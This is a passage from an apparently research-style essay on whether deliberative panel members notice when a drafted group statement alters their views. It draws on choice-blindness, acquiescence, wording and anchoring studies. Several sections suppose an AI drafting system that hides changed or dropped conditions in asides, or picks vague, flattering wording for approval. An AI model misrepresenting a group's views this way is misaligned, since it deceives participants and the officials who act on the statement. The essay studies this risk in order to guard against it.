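### Ranking the changes to the congestion-charge statement

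These findings suggest how easily readers would miss the change in each altered version of the panel's sentence. The ranking is an inference, because the experiments used trivia and short stories, not statements readers had helped negotiate.

| Change | What a member has to notice | Nine conditional supporters | Three opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accompaniment | The buses no longer come first | Likely to miss it | Likely to miss it, since they reject the charge either way |
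| Missing minority | "Most of us" has become "We" | Very likely to miss it | More likely to catch it |
| Reversal | "Support" has become "oppose" | Likely to catch it | Likely to catch it |

Panel members will probably miss the change to "together with better bus services" because the new wording still mentions everything they discussed. Those who assume the buses come first may even read that order into the altered sentence. When Fillenbaum (1974) asked people to paraphrase odd sentences such as "John got dressed and had a bath", they tended to change them to match what normally happens.

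The reversal changes the main claim, which readers check most carefully. A changed condition is more likely to go unnoticed because it can appear in a less prominent place and leave the main claim intact. A drafting system could make it even harder to notice by putting it between commas, like the asides in Baker and Wagner's experiments: "A congestion charge, introduced together with better bus services, has the support of most of us." But position made a difference of only 8 to 11 percentage points in those experiments, so closeness of meaning probably matters more. Their asides were also incidental facts, whereas some panel members may have spent the evening arguing about this condition.

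Readers can miss even a reversal of meaning. Opposites share nearly every feature except the one that matters, and Beucler and colleagues used "win" as a close substitute for "lose" in a question about Germany and the Second World War. In the Lund group's moral survey, people accepted about half of the reversed opinions. Reversals that depend on several negatives may be even harder to notice. Wason and Reich (1979) found that people often took "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" to mean that every head injury deserves attention, although it literally means that all of them should be ignored. People could accept a group statement that "no bus delay is too short to be ignored" for the same reason.

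The omission of the minority is the hardest change for the nine supporters to catch. "We support a congestion charge" can mean that every member supports it or that the panel as a body does. Supporters don't need to decide which, much as Koh's readers didn't need to know who asked for the table, but an opponent has good reason to, because the first reading is false about her.

The panel as a whole could still be more likely to object to the accompaniment, because more members are in a position to notice it. If each of the nine supporters independently has a 10% chance of objecting to it, the chance of at least one objection is 61%. Each of the three opponents would need a 27% chance of objecting to the missing minority for that change to be equally likely to draw an objection.

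### Conditions that disappear altogether

A drafting system could also delete the condition and write only "Most of us support a congestion charge." Every word of this is true of the panel, so a member who compares each word with her memory will find no mismatch. To object, she has to recall the condition unprompted and notice that it is missing. Omissions are probably harder to catch than wrong words, but experiments on semantic illusions cannot confirm this, because they always give the reader a wrong word to find.

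Research on other materials gives some support. Uchino and Hakoda, in *Asymmetric Effects of Added versus Deleted Feature of Stimulus on Recognition Memory*, review studies in which people recognised additions more easily than deletions in pictures, proofreading and other tasks. They caution that few of these studies controlled for how typical the original looked or how the change affected its typicality. Queen Mary University of London's *Spot the difference predicts model of human visual attention* reports that people comparing two pictures were more likely to notice additions or removals than even major changes in colour.

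The people in that study saw both pictures in alternation, whereas a panel member sees only the altered text unless the convener also shows her the sentence the panel agreed. The proofreading studies also differ from sign-off because they tested misspellings, which are visible in the word itself, while a sentence that has lost a condition can still read correctly.

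## What makes an altered opinion more likely to be caught

A panel member's chance of catching a changed statement depends on her own opinion as well as on the wording. To find out which opinions and people best resist choice blindness, researchers have compared the alterations that participants corrected with those they accepted. These comparisons predict who objects to a change, but *Restoring sight in choice blindness* found that the people who object are not quite the same as the people who notice.

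The most consistent predictor is how strongly someone agreed or disagreed in the first place.

| Predictor | Evidence | Direction | Confidence in the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the original answer | Moral and political surveys in Sweden and Argentina | People catch changes to stronger answers more often | High for full reversals |
| Confidence in that answer | Two Swedish experiments found a link; a smaller study was unclear | People catch changes to confident answers more often | Moderate |
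| Distance the answer moved | Few studies separate distance from strength | Longer moves may be easier to catch | Low |
| Analytic skill | One survey found a link; a small face experiment did not | Skilled people catch more | Low |
| Political involvement | Surveys in Sweden and Argentina | No consistent effect | Moderate |
| Similarity of the options | Faces, chairs and pension funds | Mixed | Low |
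| Personal consequences | One experiment with adolescents, one with children | No consistent effect | Low |
| Memory of the answer | Face ratings and pension choices | Little effect on objections at the time | Moderate |
| Having caught an earlier change | Mostly experiments with faces | People who catch one change catch more later | Moderate |

### Strong and confident opinions

In the moral survey, Hall and colleagues found that the more strongly people had agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more likely they were to correct its reversal, although they still missed 31.4% of the reversals at the ends of the scale. In Rieznik and colleagues' face-to-face experiment in Argentina, the estimated detection rate rose from 14% for neutral answers to 40% for the strongest.

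People are also more likely to catch a change to an answer they were confident in. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked people how far they agreed with political proposals and how confident they were in each answer, both on scales from 0 to 100. They then moved some answers to the opposite side of the agreement scale. In the first experiment, with 140 people, average confidence was 70 for the altered answers participants corrected and 56 for those they accepted. In the second, with 232 people, the averages were 77 and 58. Confidence scores for corrected and accepted answers overlapped a great deal. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a random corrected answer from the first experiment would have a higher score than a random accepted one only about two times in three.

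People who feel strongly about an issue also tend to feel confident, so it is hard to tell which matters more. In the second experiment, strength of feeling and confidence each predicted correction separately. Strandberg, Hall and colleagues tested eight possible predictors with 118 people in *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2019), but found clear evidence only for strength. Neither how important people considered an issue nor how committed they felt to their answer, a measure that included confidence, clearly predicted correction. The estimate for commitment was in the expected direction and too imprecise to rule out a real effect, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

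The online experiment in Argentina also linked confidence to detection, but people rated their confidence after seeing the altered answer. A low rating could mean that they had already sensed something wrong.

Having strong convictions in general doesn't seem to make people more likely to catch an altered opinion. In the moral survey, people who considered their moral opinions strong were no more likely to correct reversals. Hall and colleagues found the same for political certainty in the Swedish election experiment. Detection seems to depend on how strongly people feel about the point that has changed, so a convener can't assume that the most opinionated members of a panel will check every sentence well.

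### How far the answer moved

Most of these experiments also moved stronger answers further. On the moral survey's nine-point scale, a reversal turned a 1 into a 9 but a 4 into only a 6. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that strength might not have predicted detection if every answer had been moved the same distance.

The 2019 study by Strandberg and colleagues tried to separate the two. Suppose someone's answer is 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the program moves it to 35. The answer moves 30 points to reach the midpoint and another 15 beyond it:

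total distance = strength of the answer + distance past the midpoint

The program chose the distance past the midpoint at random, so it was unrelated to strength. The odds of correction were about 5.9 times as high when strength was one standard deviation (13.9 points) greater. They were about 1.7 times as high when the distance was one standard deviation greater, but this effect could have been due to chance.

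This only partly solves the problem, because a strong answer is still further from the midpoint. If every point of distance counts equally, the published estimates imply that distance accounts for about a third of the apparent effect of strength.

An experiment with faces came closer to the test Hall and colleagues had in mind. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate, from 1 to 10, how sympathetic they found 20 women's faces. The researchers then moved three of each person's ratings by three points towards the other end of the scale. The strongest ratings (1, 2, 9 and 10) stayed on the same side of the scale, while the others crossed the midpoint. The published totals imply that participants caught 16 of 43 changes to the strongest ratings (37%) and 91 of 221 changes to the rest (41%).

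When every rating moved the same distance, people therefore didn't catch changes to strong ratings noticeably more often than changes to weaker ones. But crossing the midpoint may have made the changes to weaker ratings easier to catch, which would hide any advantage of strong ratings. People are also unlikely to hold their rating of a stranger's face as a conviction.

In the election experiment, the distance an answer was moved did not differ between corrected and uncorrected answers. But the experimenter chose each distance to make the whole form look believable, so this is weak evidence that distance doesn't matter.

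Even people who correct an answer may not realise that somebody else changed it. In the 2019 study, participants who made corrections said in similar proportions that they had misread something, that the equipment was at fault, or that they had changed their minds. A panel member who thinks she has changed her mind may ask for different wording without telling the convener that the draft was inaccurate.

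### Skill, care and political involvement

In their second 2018 experiment, Strandberg and colleagues gave participants three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. One asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer is five cents, not ten. For each additional puzzle participants solved, their odds of correcting an altered answer were about 50% higher. The researchers don't know whether solving more puzzles reflects better memory, more developed opinions or something else.

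*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found no such link among 32 people in Singapore who chose between faces. Participants reported only 27 swaps in total, too few to reveal a moderate effect. Analytic skill may also be more useful for noticing a change to a written proposal than for noticing a swapped face. Neither this experiment nor the 2019 study found that people who enjoy effortful thinking caught more changes.

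Knowledge of the subject may help too. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, had 98 people in Ireland build imaginary pension portfolios of three to six funds, then replaced one fund. Each additional correct answer in a short financial quiz raised the chance of detection by 8 percentage points, and each additional minute spent choosing raised it by 4. Each additional fund lowered it by 6 points. This last result is particularly relevant to group statements because only one of several items had been changed.

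These estimates are less certain than they look, because McLaughlin and Somerville used one-sided tests, which assume the direction of an effect in advance. Under the usual two-sided tests, only the link between detection and time spent choosing would remain statistically significant, and people who took longer may simply have cared more. Participants who already had a pension were 25 percentage points less likely to detect a change, perhaps because the task interested them less, so familiarity with a subject may make people less attentive as well as better informed.

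The findings on political involvement seem to conflict, partly because some later papers describe earlier results inaccurately. In the moral survey by Hall and colleagues, politically active people who rated statements about current issues spotted more reversals than politically active people who rated abstract principles. This does not show that active people spot more reversals than inactive people given the same statements, but the 2019 study cites the survey as evidence that politically involved people correct more.

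Political involvement may help people who know a particular issue well, but it is a poor guide to who will catch a change. The 2018 paper found no link between involvement and detection. It contrasts this result with the election experiment, but that experiment found no link either, nor did the face-to-face experiment in Argentina. The 2019 estimate was too imprecise to show whether there is a link.

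### Personal consequences and similar options

*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues, 2014) found little evidence that pupils check a choice more carefully when it affects their own lives, even though people remember information better when it concerns them. In the study, 87 German pupils aged 11 to 16 chose between pictures of classroom chairs and other school items. Some believed that their headmaster would use their answers to decide what to buy, while the others were only stating a preference. When the researchers swapped the chosen chair, 11.1% of the first group and 9.5% of the second objected at the time.

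Only nine pupils objected, so the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. The results for 117 younger children were inconsistent. Personal relevance seemed to help older children when they chose between toys, but when they chose between erasers, they did slightly worse if the choice was relevant. The comparison was also less direct, because the children either said which item they liked better or answered a factual question, such as which animal was faster.

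These results need not conflict with the evidence on strong opinions. A pupil may know that her choice of chair counts and still have no strong preference between two chairs. Similarly, a congestion charge may affect a panel member every day without giving her a firm view on whether the buses must improve first.

Researchers have also begun to study choice blindness in professional settings where the stakes can be much higher, such as the military (*Choice Blindness in a Military Setting*, 2026). Such studies can test the role of consequences only if the choices matter to participants, which was not the case with the imaginary pensions.

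The results on similarity are also mixed. The original face experiment, the Singapore experiment and the chair experiment found no effect, while the covert-detection experiment with faces found one. In the pension study, participants detected 24.5% of the swaps between similar funds and 33.8% of those between funds with very different risks. The similar swap always came first and anyone who detected it left the experiment, so the 33.8% comes only from people who had already missed one swap. It probably understates how noticeable the larger change was. The studies also measured different kinds of similarity, and two chairs may look alike but differ in the one feature a pupil cares about. For written statements, the experiments on close word meanings are a better guide.

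### Remembering the original answer

Sagana and colleagues tested whether choice blindness occurs because people forget what they chose. They told participants that some of their ratings had changed and asked them to recall the originals. Participants recalled the exact rating in 52.3% of the cases where they had caught the change and 42.7% of those where they had missed it, a difference that was not statistically significant. They gave the altered rating as their own in fewer than 3% of cases, so it had rarely replaced the original in their memory.

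Participants may have judged the faces afresh instead of remembering their ratings, which would also produce similar numbers. The alterations did affect recall a little. The ratings people gave were further from the originals after a change (0.53 points on average, compared with 0.27 without one) and tended to shift in the direction of the change.

The pension study also suggests that people can remember a choice and still accept a different one. Scores on a short memory quiz did not predict whether people noticed a swap. Of the 115 explanations people gave after missing a swap, 71 described the fund they had originally chosen, although the screen showed another.

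Eyewitness research gives more support to the memory explanation. Sauerland (2014), in *This is the person you selected*, cites an experiment in which people who had correctly identified someone from a line-up were more likely to say afterwards that the researchers had swapped their choice. But according to Sagana and colleagues, those who objected at the time had not been more accurate. A good memory can help people work out later that a choice was swapped, but to object at the time they also have to think of checking. At sign-off, a panel member may remember the agreed sentence well but never compare it with the draft.

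### After the first catch

People who have caught one alteration are more likely to catch the next. In the Singapore experiment, the number of swaps a person had already reported was by far the strongest predictor of whether they would report another. Exposure to more swaps, by itself, slightly lowered the chance of reporting one. Part of this pattern probably comes from differences between people, since an observant person is likely to catch both early and late swaps.

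People who notice one swap can still miss others. Of the 12 participants who reported at least one swap, seven missed a later one, and only one person reported all five. Wu found that even annotators who described the manipulation afterwards had missed most of the swaps they encountered.

Earlier trials can make people more or less likely to catch an altered opinion. In the experiment by Sagana and colleagues, detection rose from 35% for the first altered rating to 47% for the third. In Vogel's experiment, detection fell after a run of accurate trials. A panel that has just caught an error may therefore read the next draft more closely than one that has approved five accurate drafts.

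### Weak opinions and small changes in group statements

People are least likely to notice a change to an opinion they hold weakly or have only just formed. Suppose a draft reverses the view of the three opponents of the congestion charge, and only they can notice. If each objects independently at the 40% rate estimated for the strongest answers in Argentina, the chance that at least one will object is 78%. At the 14% rate for neutral answers, it is 36%.

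Deliberation produces many such opinions, since participants are meant to learn about a subject and reconsider their views. A member who arrives opposed to the charge in principle has a long-held position to compare with the draft. Another may have accepted the condition about buses only in the last half hour, after hearing someone argue for it. Researchers have not tested opinions formed this way. Wu's annotators are perhaps the closest comparison, although they had not discussed the texts with anyone.

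Researchers have also tested small changes far less than full reversals. Most of the political experiments moved answers across the midpoint, so that support became opposition. The online experiment in Argentina moved them only just across, to 40 or 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, but this still changed which side people appeared to be on. In *Depolarizing American voters*, the researchers moved strong ratings towards the middle, and they note that nobody has yet compared this with moving moderate ratings outwards. They also suspect that people might react differently if the altered answers made them look "wishy-washy" instead of open-minded. A divided panel may likewise object less to a draft that makes it sound reasonable than to one that makes it sound confused.

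Conditional and unconditional supporters of the charge might both rate it 80 out of 100, so dropping a condition from someone's opinion may not change their rating. Experiments that alter such ratings therefore can't show how often people would notice a missing condition.

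## How wording and agreement bias raise endorsement

A panel member can approve an unaltered statement without sharing its view. Some people tend to agree with any statement they are shown, and some wordings get more agreement than others that make the same proposal. A convener who only counts approvals may therefore overestimate support for a group statement.

### Why people say yes

Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) report in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* that more than a hundred studies have found acquiescence. They describe several possible causes, each with some evidence. Some people may agree to be polite and avoid friction. Others may assume that the researcher believes the statement, and defer to someone who seems to know more.

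Low effort can also raise agreement, because people testing a claim tend to search their memory for reasons to think it true, and someone in a hurry may stop at the first one. A hurried respondent who is asked whether doctors usually discuss treatments with their patients may remember a doctor who did, and agree. If the question had said "rarely", the same person might have remembered a doctor who did not, and agreed with that instead.

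People also acquiesce in online surveys that they fill in alone, so politeness towards an interviewer can't be the whole explanation. A panel member has more reason to be polite than someone answering alone, since she may have spent the evening with the convener's staff. She has probably also thought harder about the question than a typical survey respondent, though she may think less carefully if the meeting runs late.

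### Statements and their opposites

Hill and Roberts measured acquiescence by showing people either a claim or its opposite, chosen at random (*Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, 2023, corrected in 2025). For example, some people judged the claim that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others judged the claim that he had not. Without acquiescence, the share who accept a claim should equal the share who reject its opposite.

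Hill and Roberts asked 53 such questions in six surveys in the United States and China. In all but one case, more people accepted the original claim than rejected its opposite. The gap was especially large for the true claim that the FBI director had told Congress about new emails on Hillary Clinton's server shortly before the 2016 election. 64% accepted it, but only 22% rejected the statement that he had not. The gap also appeared for opinions. For example, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat, but only 52% disagreed that candidates need not accept one.

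Some of this agreement came from careless or dishonest respondents. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) found that Hill and Roberts had misread the education codes of 14 people. The corrected data suggested that people with postgraduate degrees acquiesced most, contrary to decades of earlier research. Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 on the original survey platform and on a panel known for better responses.

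| Survey | People analysed | Average acquiescence | More among the highly educated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original platform, 2020 | 1,400 | 14.7 points | Yes |
| Original platform, 2025 | 2,193 | 11.7 points | Yes |
| Better panel, 2025 | 3,036 | 4.9 points | No |

Cruz and colleagues conclude that the education result came from inattentive people and from people who lied about their degrees. The result did not fully disappear among people who passed every attention check. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) likewise found that trap questions improved data quality only somewhat. Pew measured acquiescence as the share of people who answered yes to at least 10 of 15 questions.

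A citizens' assembly is probably closer to the better panel, because its members have given up their time and met the organisers. An online consultation that pays strangers a small fee could be closer to the original platform.

### Correcting for people who always say yes

A convener who consults many people can use paired opposites to estimate how much agreement is genuine. Suppose a share *a* of participants say yes to anything, and a share *t* of the others truly agree with the statement. One random half of the participants see the statement and the other half see its opposite. The shares who agree are

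A₁ = a + (1 − a)t

A₂ = a + (1 − a)(1 − t)

Adding these gives 1 + a, because everyone who answers sincerely agrees with exactly one of the two. So

a = A₁ + A₂ − 1

t = (A₁ − a) ÷ (1 − a)

If 62% agree with the statement and 55% with its opposite, *a* is 17% and *t* is 0.45 ÷ 0.83, or about 54%, so the statement still has a narrow majority. The correction matters more for unpopular views. If 17% of respondents are yes-sayers, a position that only 10% of the others hold would appear to have 25% support.

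Hill and Roberts use a slightly different correction, which averages the share who accept the statement (here 62%) and the share who reject its opposite (45%), giving 53.5%. Under the model above, this assumes that the yes-sayers are evenly split on the question.

Both corrections depend on assumptions that can fail:

- **The two halves hold the same opinions.** Random assignment ensures this only roughly. In the example, the margin of error for *a* is about 4 points with 1,000 people in each half. If a panel of 12 split into two groups of six, it would be more than 50 points, so the method is useless for a small panel.
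- **Nobody always says no.** If some people do, the formula gives the share of yes-sayers minus the share of no-sayers.
- **Everyone else has a view.** If people can answer "not sure", the formula for *a* gives too low a figure. Subtracting the share who reject the opposite from the share who accept the original avoids this problem, provided that equally many people are unsure about each version.
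- **People read the opposite correctly.** Where most people agree with the original statement, those who overlook the word "not" will look like yes-sayers.
- **The statements really are opposites.** This is hard to achieve with a conditional statement. The three opponents of the congestion charge would reject "we support a charge, but only if bus services improve first". They would also reject "we support a charge even if bus services do not improve".

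The model's group of people who always say yes is also a simplification. If a fixed share of people agreed with everything, the gap would be the same for every statement, but it ranged from −12.5 to 43 points across the rumours and conspiracy theories that Hill and Roberts tested. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) also found that acquiescence varied across samples and subjects. A convener therefore can't measure acquiescence once and apply the same correction to every later statement.

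### Questions that name the options

The convener could instead avoid asking people whether they agree. Saris and colleagues compared agree–disagree questions with questions that name the possible answers, using experiments in the European Social Survey. In 14 countries, people first said how often doctors discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it, on a scale from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always". About an hour later, one random group of them rated their agreement that doctors usually do this, and another that doctors rarely do.

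The researchers scored each format by how much of the variation in people's answers reflected differences in their opinions:

quality = reliability × validity

Random error lowers reliability, and validity falls when people's answers depend on the question's format as well as their opinion. Multiplying reliability by validity gave 0.74 (0.74 × 1) for the question that named the options, 0.37 (0.59 × 0.62) for the statement with "usually" and 0.20 for the one with "rarely". But when the topic was whether doctors keep the truth from their patients, the question that named the options did worse than the "usually" statement, perhaps because patients can't know the answer.

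In another experiment, people in ten countries described their jobs. Questions that named the options scored about 0.80, while statements rated from "not at all true" to "very true" scored about 0.60. The difference came almost entirely from random error, so acquiescence was probably not the main cause. Naming the options may therefore help by making a question easier to answer. The SOM Institute (2023), a Swedish survey organisation, suggests that it may also make people think harder, based on an eye-tracking study.

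*Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) argues that there is little evidence that replacing agree/disagree questions with ones that offer specific answers improves data quality. The effect on a headline figure can also be modest. When YouGov asked people in Britain whether they agreed that the government was not doing enough to help Ukraine, 22% agreed, or 24% when the question said "agree or disagree". When the options were too little, too much and about the right amount, 17% chose "too little". Some of that drop may have come from offering a middle option rather than from removing the invitation to agree.

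Named options have another advantage for sign-off, because disagreement is often ambiguous. Saris and colleagues point out that someone may reject "I am generally a happy person" because she is unhappy or because she is always happy. A panel member who rejects a statement may likewise think that it overstates or understates the panel's support. The convener could ask her which, with "about right" as a third option. However, the options, their descriptions and their order can all influence answers, as Pew Research Center notes in its guide to writing questions, so whoever writes them has some influence over the result.

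### Equivalent wordings that get different answers

Two statements that commit people to the same thing can receive different levels of support. In 1941, Donald Rugg reported an experiment in which Americans were asked either whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy or whether it should forbid them. According to Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?*, 75% would not allow such speeches, but only 54% would forbid them.

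Acquiescence cannot explain this difference. At most 25% said yes to allowing the speeches and 54% said yes to forbidding them, so the formula puts the share of yes-sayers at no more than 0.25 + 0.54 − 1, or −21%. Any acquiescence would have narrowed the gap. Frankovic, who was director of surveys at CBS News, suggests that "forbid" sounds harsh while "allow" can imply approval, so people without strong opinions are reluctant to say yes to either.

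Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of Replication or Generalization?*, cite 36 repetitions in ten countries that found the effect. However, the two wordings gave nearly the same result in a 1989 American survey about a speech by an admitted communist, where 34% would forbid the speech and 35% would not allow it.

The congestion-charge panel could face a similar choice. "Most of us support a congestion charge, but only if bus services improve first" sets practically the same condition as "Most of us oppose a congestion charge unless bus services improve first", so a member could sincerely approve either. But a council officer who remembers only the main clause would report support for the charge if the panel approved the first wording and opposition if it approved the second.

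### Changes of emphasis

A drafter can also raise approval by linking a proposal to something people value. In 1974, Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether someone who opposed all churches and religion should be "allowed to speak" in their community. For half the sample, the question said "allowed the freedom to speak". Adding "the freedom" raised support from 65.8% to 71.7%, although it did not change what the speaker would be allowed to do.

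Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries. The extra words raised support by 2.8 percentage points in the United States and by 3.5 to 8.0 points in samples from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Taiwan. They had no significant effect in the other six countries, including the United Kingdom. The effect was larger where people valued freedom more. It was also limited because at least 79% of people in every country already supported free speech without the extra words. A drafting system that had learned which values a group shares could use those values in the same way.

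The best-known American example comes from the General Social Survey, which asked some people about spending on "welfare" and others about spending on "assistance to the poor". In each of the three years that Rasinski (1989) analysed, 20% to 25% said that the country spent too little on welfare, while 63% to 65% said that it spent too little on assistance to the poor. The wordings may not be equivalent, because "welfare" suggests particular government programmes and their reputation, whereas "assistance to the poor" could include help that people would not call welfare. The gap of about 40 points therefore probably reflects a difference in what people thought they were judging as well as a difference in emphasis.

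Stating a reason in the question can also have a large effect on answers. YouGov asked people in Britain about the European Convention on Human Rights using three different wordings, each shown to a random third of the sample.

| Wording | For leaving | For staying |
|---|---|---|
| The UK should leave, to control who comes in and out of the country | 38% | 41% |
| The UK should remain, so that everyone's fundamental rights have legal protection | 21% | 61% |
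| Neutral question: withdraw or stay? | 20% | 48% |

Adding a reason to leave raised support for leaving by 18 points, and a reason to stay raised support for staying by 13. These effects are larger than the 5 to 7 points that YouGov attributes to the agree–disagree format in its Ukraine experiment. However, many people in Britain have no firm view on the Convention, while YouGov chose Ukraine because opinions on it were stronger. A panel that has spent an evening on the congestion charge should be harder to sway.

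These results also show how the correction for acquiescence can mislead. The share who accepted the statement for leaving was 17 points higher than the share who rejected the statement for staying. Because each statement includes its own argument, this gap combines acquiescence with the effect of the arguments, and a convener would be wrong to conclude that 17% of people say yes to anything.

Adding a reason to a group statement can also misrepresent why people agree. Suppose the draft says that most of the panel support the charge "so that children can breathe cleaner air". Members who want less traffic may readily approve it, and the council will believe that air quality was the panel's main concern.

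### Vagueness that lets opposed readers agree

Some wordings gain approval because readers can interpret them in incompatible ways. Suppose the nine conditional supporters disagree about the charge, with three wanting £2 a day, three £5 and three £10. A statement that the charge should be £5 would satisfy only three, because three would think it too high and three too low. All nine could approve a statement that the charge "should be set at a fair level". The three opponents might approve it too, if they think the only fair level is zero.

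A precise compromise can therefore get fewer approvals than a vague phrase that leaves the disagreement unresolved. The members who approve "a fair level" are not acquiescing, and nothing in the text is false. They might object if they knew how the others read the phrase, but a panel that sees only the approvals will think it has reached an agreement.

Adding "the freedom" changes a proposal's emphasis and makes it more attractive, but the proposal stays clear. A vague phrase like "a fair level" leaves readers to supply their own proposal. Vague wording is more dangerous to a minority because whoever carries out the statement decides what it means.

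### What happens when a drafter selects for approval

A drafting system that writes several candidate statements and chooses the one with the highest predicted approval can favour agreeable wording, even if nobody wants to steer the group.

Suppose approval of a candidate depends on how well it fits the participants' opinions and on how agreeable its wording is. Suppose also that these vary independently from one candidate to the next and follow a normal distribution. Fit changes approval by a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 4 percentage points, and wording by 3. The standard deviation of approval is then

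√(4² + 3²) = 5 points

If the system predicts approval perfectly, the best of 32 candidates will score about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean on average, or a little over 10 points. Wording accounts for 3² ÷ 5², or 36%, of the variation, so it also accounts for 36% of the gain.

| Number of candidates | Gain from better fit | Gain from agreeable wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
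| 4 | 3.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 32 | 6.6 points | 3.7 points |

These figures are invented, but the pattern follows from the selection rule. With more candidates, the chosen statement is both better and more flattering, and the approval rate does not show how much of the gain comes from each. If wording is agreeable because it is vague, the system may even choose a candidate that fits the group less well than one it rejected.

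This risk is separate from the directional bias that Tsirtsis and colleagues found when models edited text. A model with no political leaning could still learn that people approve of statements containing "fair", "balanced" and "working together".

When participants rank candidate statements, as the Habermas Machine asks them to, acquiescence alone gives no candidate an advantage, because someone who would say yes to every statement still has to put one first. Acquiescence also doesn't explain why participants rated the machine's statements above the human mediators', since it should have raised both sets of ratings. It could still inflate the absolute level of endorsement. Ranking doesn't prevent participants from favoring a statement because it is emphatic or vague.

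Röttger and colleagues found that less exaggerated paragraphs won less approval, which suggests that something similar can happen with AI-written text. However, they studied individual opinions and did not test whether groups prefer vague statements. Selecting statements for approval also does not have to produce poor summaries, since outside judges rated the Habermas Machine's statements higher than the mediators' for quality, clarity and informativeness.

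### Telling common ground from vagueness

Defenders of broad statements can reply that people who disagree about a policy often share something worth recording. Tessler and colleagues' idea of common ground allows for this. Defenders can also argue that a system succeeds when it finds wording everyone can accept, since a drafter who insisted on precision about every disputed point might never produce a statement the whole group could support.

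The reply is right about breadth, but a statement can be broad without being vague. All 12 panel members could approve "Any congestion charge should wait until bus services have improved." The nine supporters want that, and the three opponents would prefer no charge but would want any charge to wait. The statement leaves out whether there should be a charge but gives the council a clear instruction about timing.

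The convener can tell the two apart by describing a specific decision and asking everyone who approved the statement whether the decision would comply with it. Members should answer separately, before they hear one another's interpretations.

| Statement | Decision by the city | Complies | Does not comply | Chance that two random approvers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any charge should wait until bus services have improved | Starts the charge in March and improves the buses in September | 0 | 12 | 0% |
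| Any charge should be set at a fair level | Improves the buses, then charges everyone £5, including night-shift workers | 6 | 6 | 55% |

In the second row, the supporters who wanted £5 or £10 accept the charge as fair, while those who wanted £2 and the three opponents do not. Both statements have 12 approvals, but only the first has a shared meaning. The convener should choose decisions the city might really make, because a strange enough example makes almost any sentence ambiguous. It also helps to ask the same question of a council officer who was not at the discussion, since she will act on the words without knowing what the panel meant.

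A broad statement can still be useful when people disagree over an example. The panel could keep the phrase "a fair level" and add that members disagreed about the price and about whether night-shift workers should pay. That version might receive fewer approvals, and in that case a system that selects only for approval would not choose it.

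## How a draft shifts the opinions used to judge it

A panel member who checks a draft against her own opinion assumes that reading the draft hasn't changed that opinion. If it has, her opinion may now match the draft, and she may in good faith approve a statement she would have rejected an hour earlier. Psychologists have studied a similar problem with numbers for about fifty years.

### Anchoring on numbers

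In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked about quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Participants first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65. Rewarding accuracy did not reduce the difference.

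Researchers express the size of this effect as an anchoring index:

(45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 would mean that people ignored the anchors, and an index of 1 would mean that their estimates differed by as much as the anchors did.

One explanation for anchoring, called insufficient adjustment, is that people start from the anchor, move away from it until they reach a value that seems plausible, and stop too soon. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed instead that the anchor affects which facts come to mind. *Anchoring Revisited* illustrates this with the question of whether Germany's average annual temperature is above or below 20°C. People tend to consider whether it could be 20°C, so they think of facts that fit, such as hot summers, and those facts influence their estimate.

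Studies have cast doubt on both explanations. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, ran five experiments and found no evidence of this selective recall, although anchoring itself was robust. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* found no evidence that people adjust in a single direction away from the anchor. A simpler possibility, also described in *Anchoring Revisited*, is that people assume an experimenter would only mention a number close to the right answer. A panel member has even more reason to assume that a draft is roughly right, because the convener presents it as a summary of the panel's views.

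Anchoring is among the most reliable effects in psychology. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, tested four anchoring questions in 36 samples totaling 6,344 people, and each question produced a significant effect in every sample. For example, people who were told that Mount Everest is more than 2,000 feet high guessed 11,800 feet on average, while people who were told that it is less than 45,500 feet high guessed 34,500. The difference between the average guesses was 52% of the difference between the anchors, which gives an anchoring index of 0.52.

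*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results and found an average difference of 0.825 standard deviations between estimates made with high and low anchors. If estimates follow a normal distribution, a typical person with a high anchor gives a higher estimate than about 80% of people with a low one. The effect was smaller or absent when people knew the number was random, as with the wheel, or when it measured something other than what they were estimating. A preprint of the same analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, also linked knowledge of the subject to weaker anchoring, so spending an evening on one question may make a panel slightly less susceptible.

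None of this shows that people anchor on drafts. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* notes that an anchor can be a piece of text, but defines anchoring as a shift in a numeric judgement. A panel member who approves a statement isn't estimating a number, and nobody can calculate an index of how far apart "together with" and "but only if" are. Separate evidence is needed to show whether drafts have a similar effect.

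### Effort, attention and opinion

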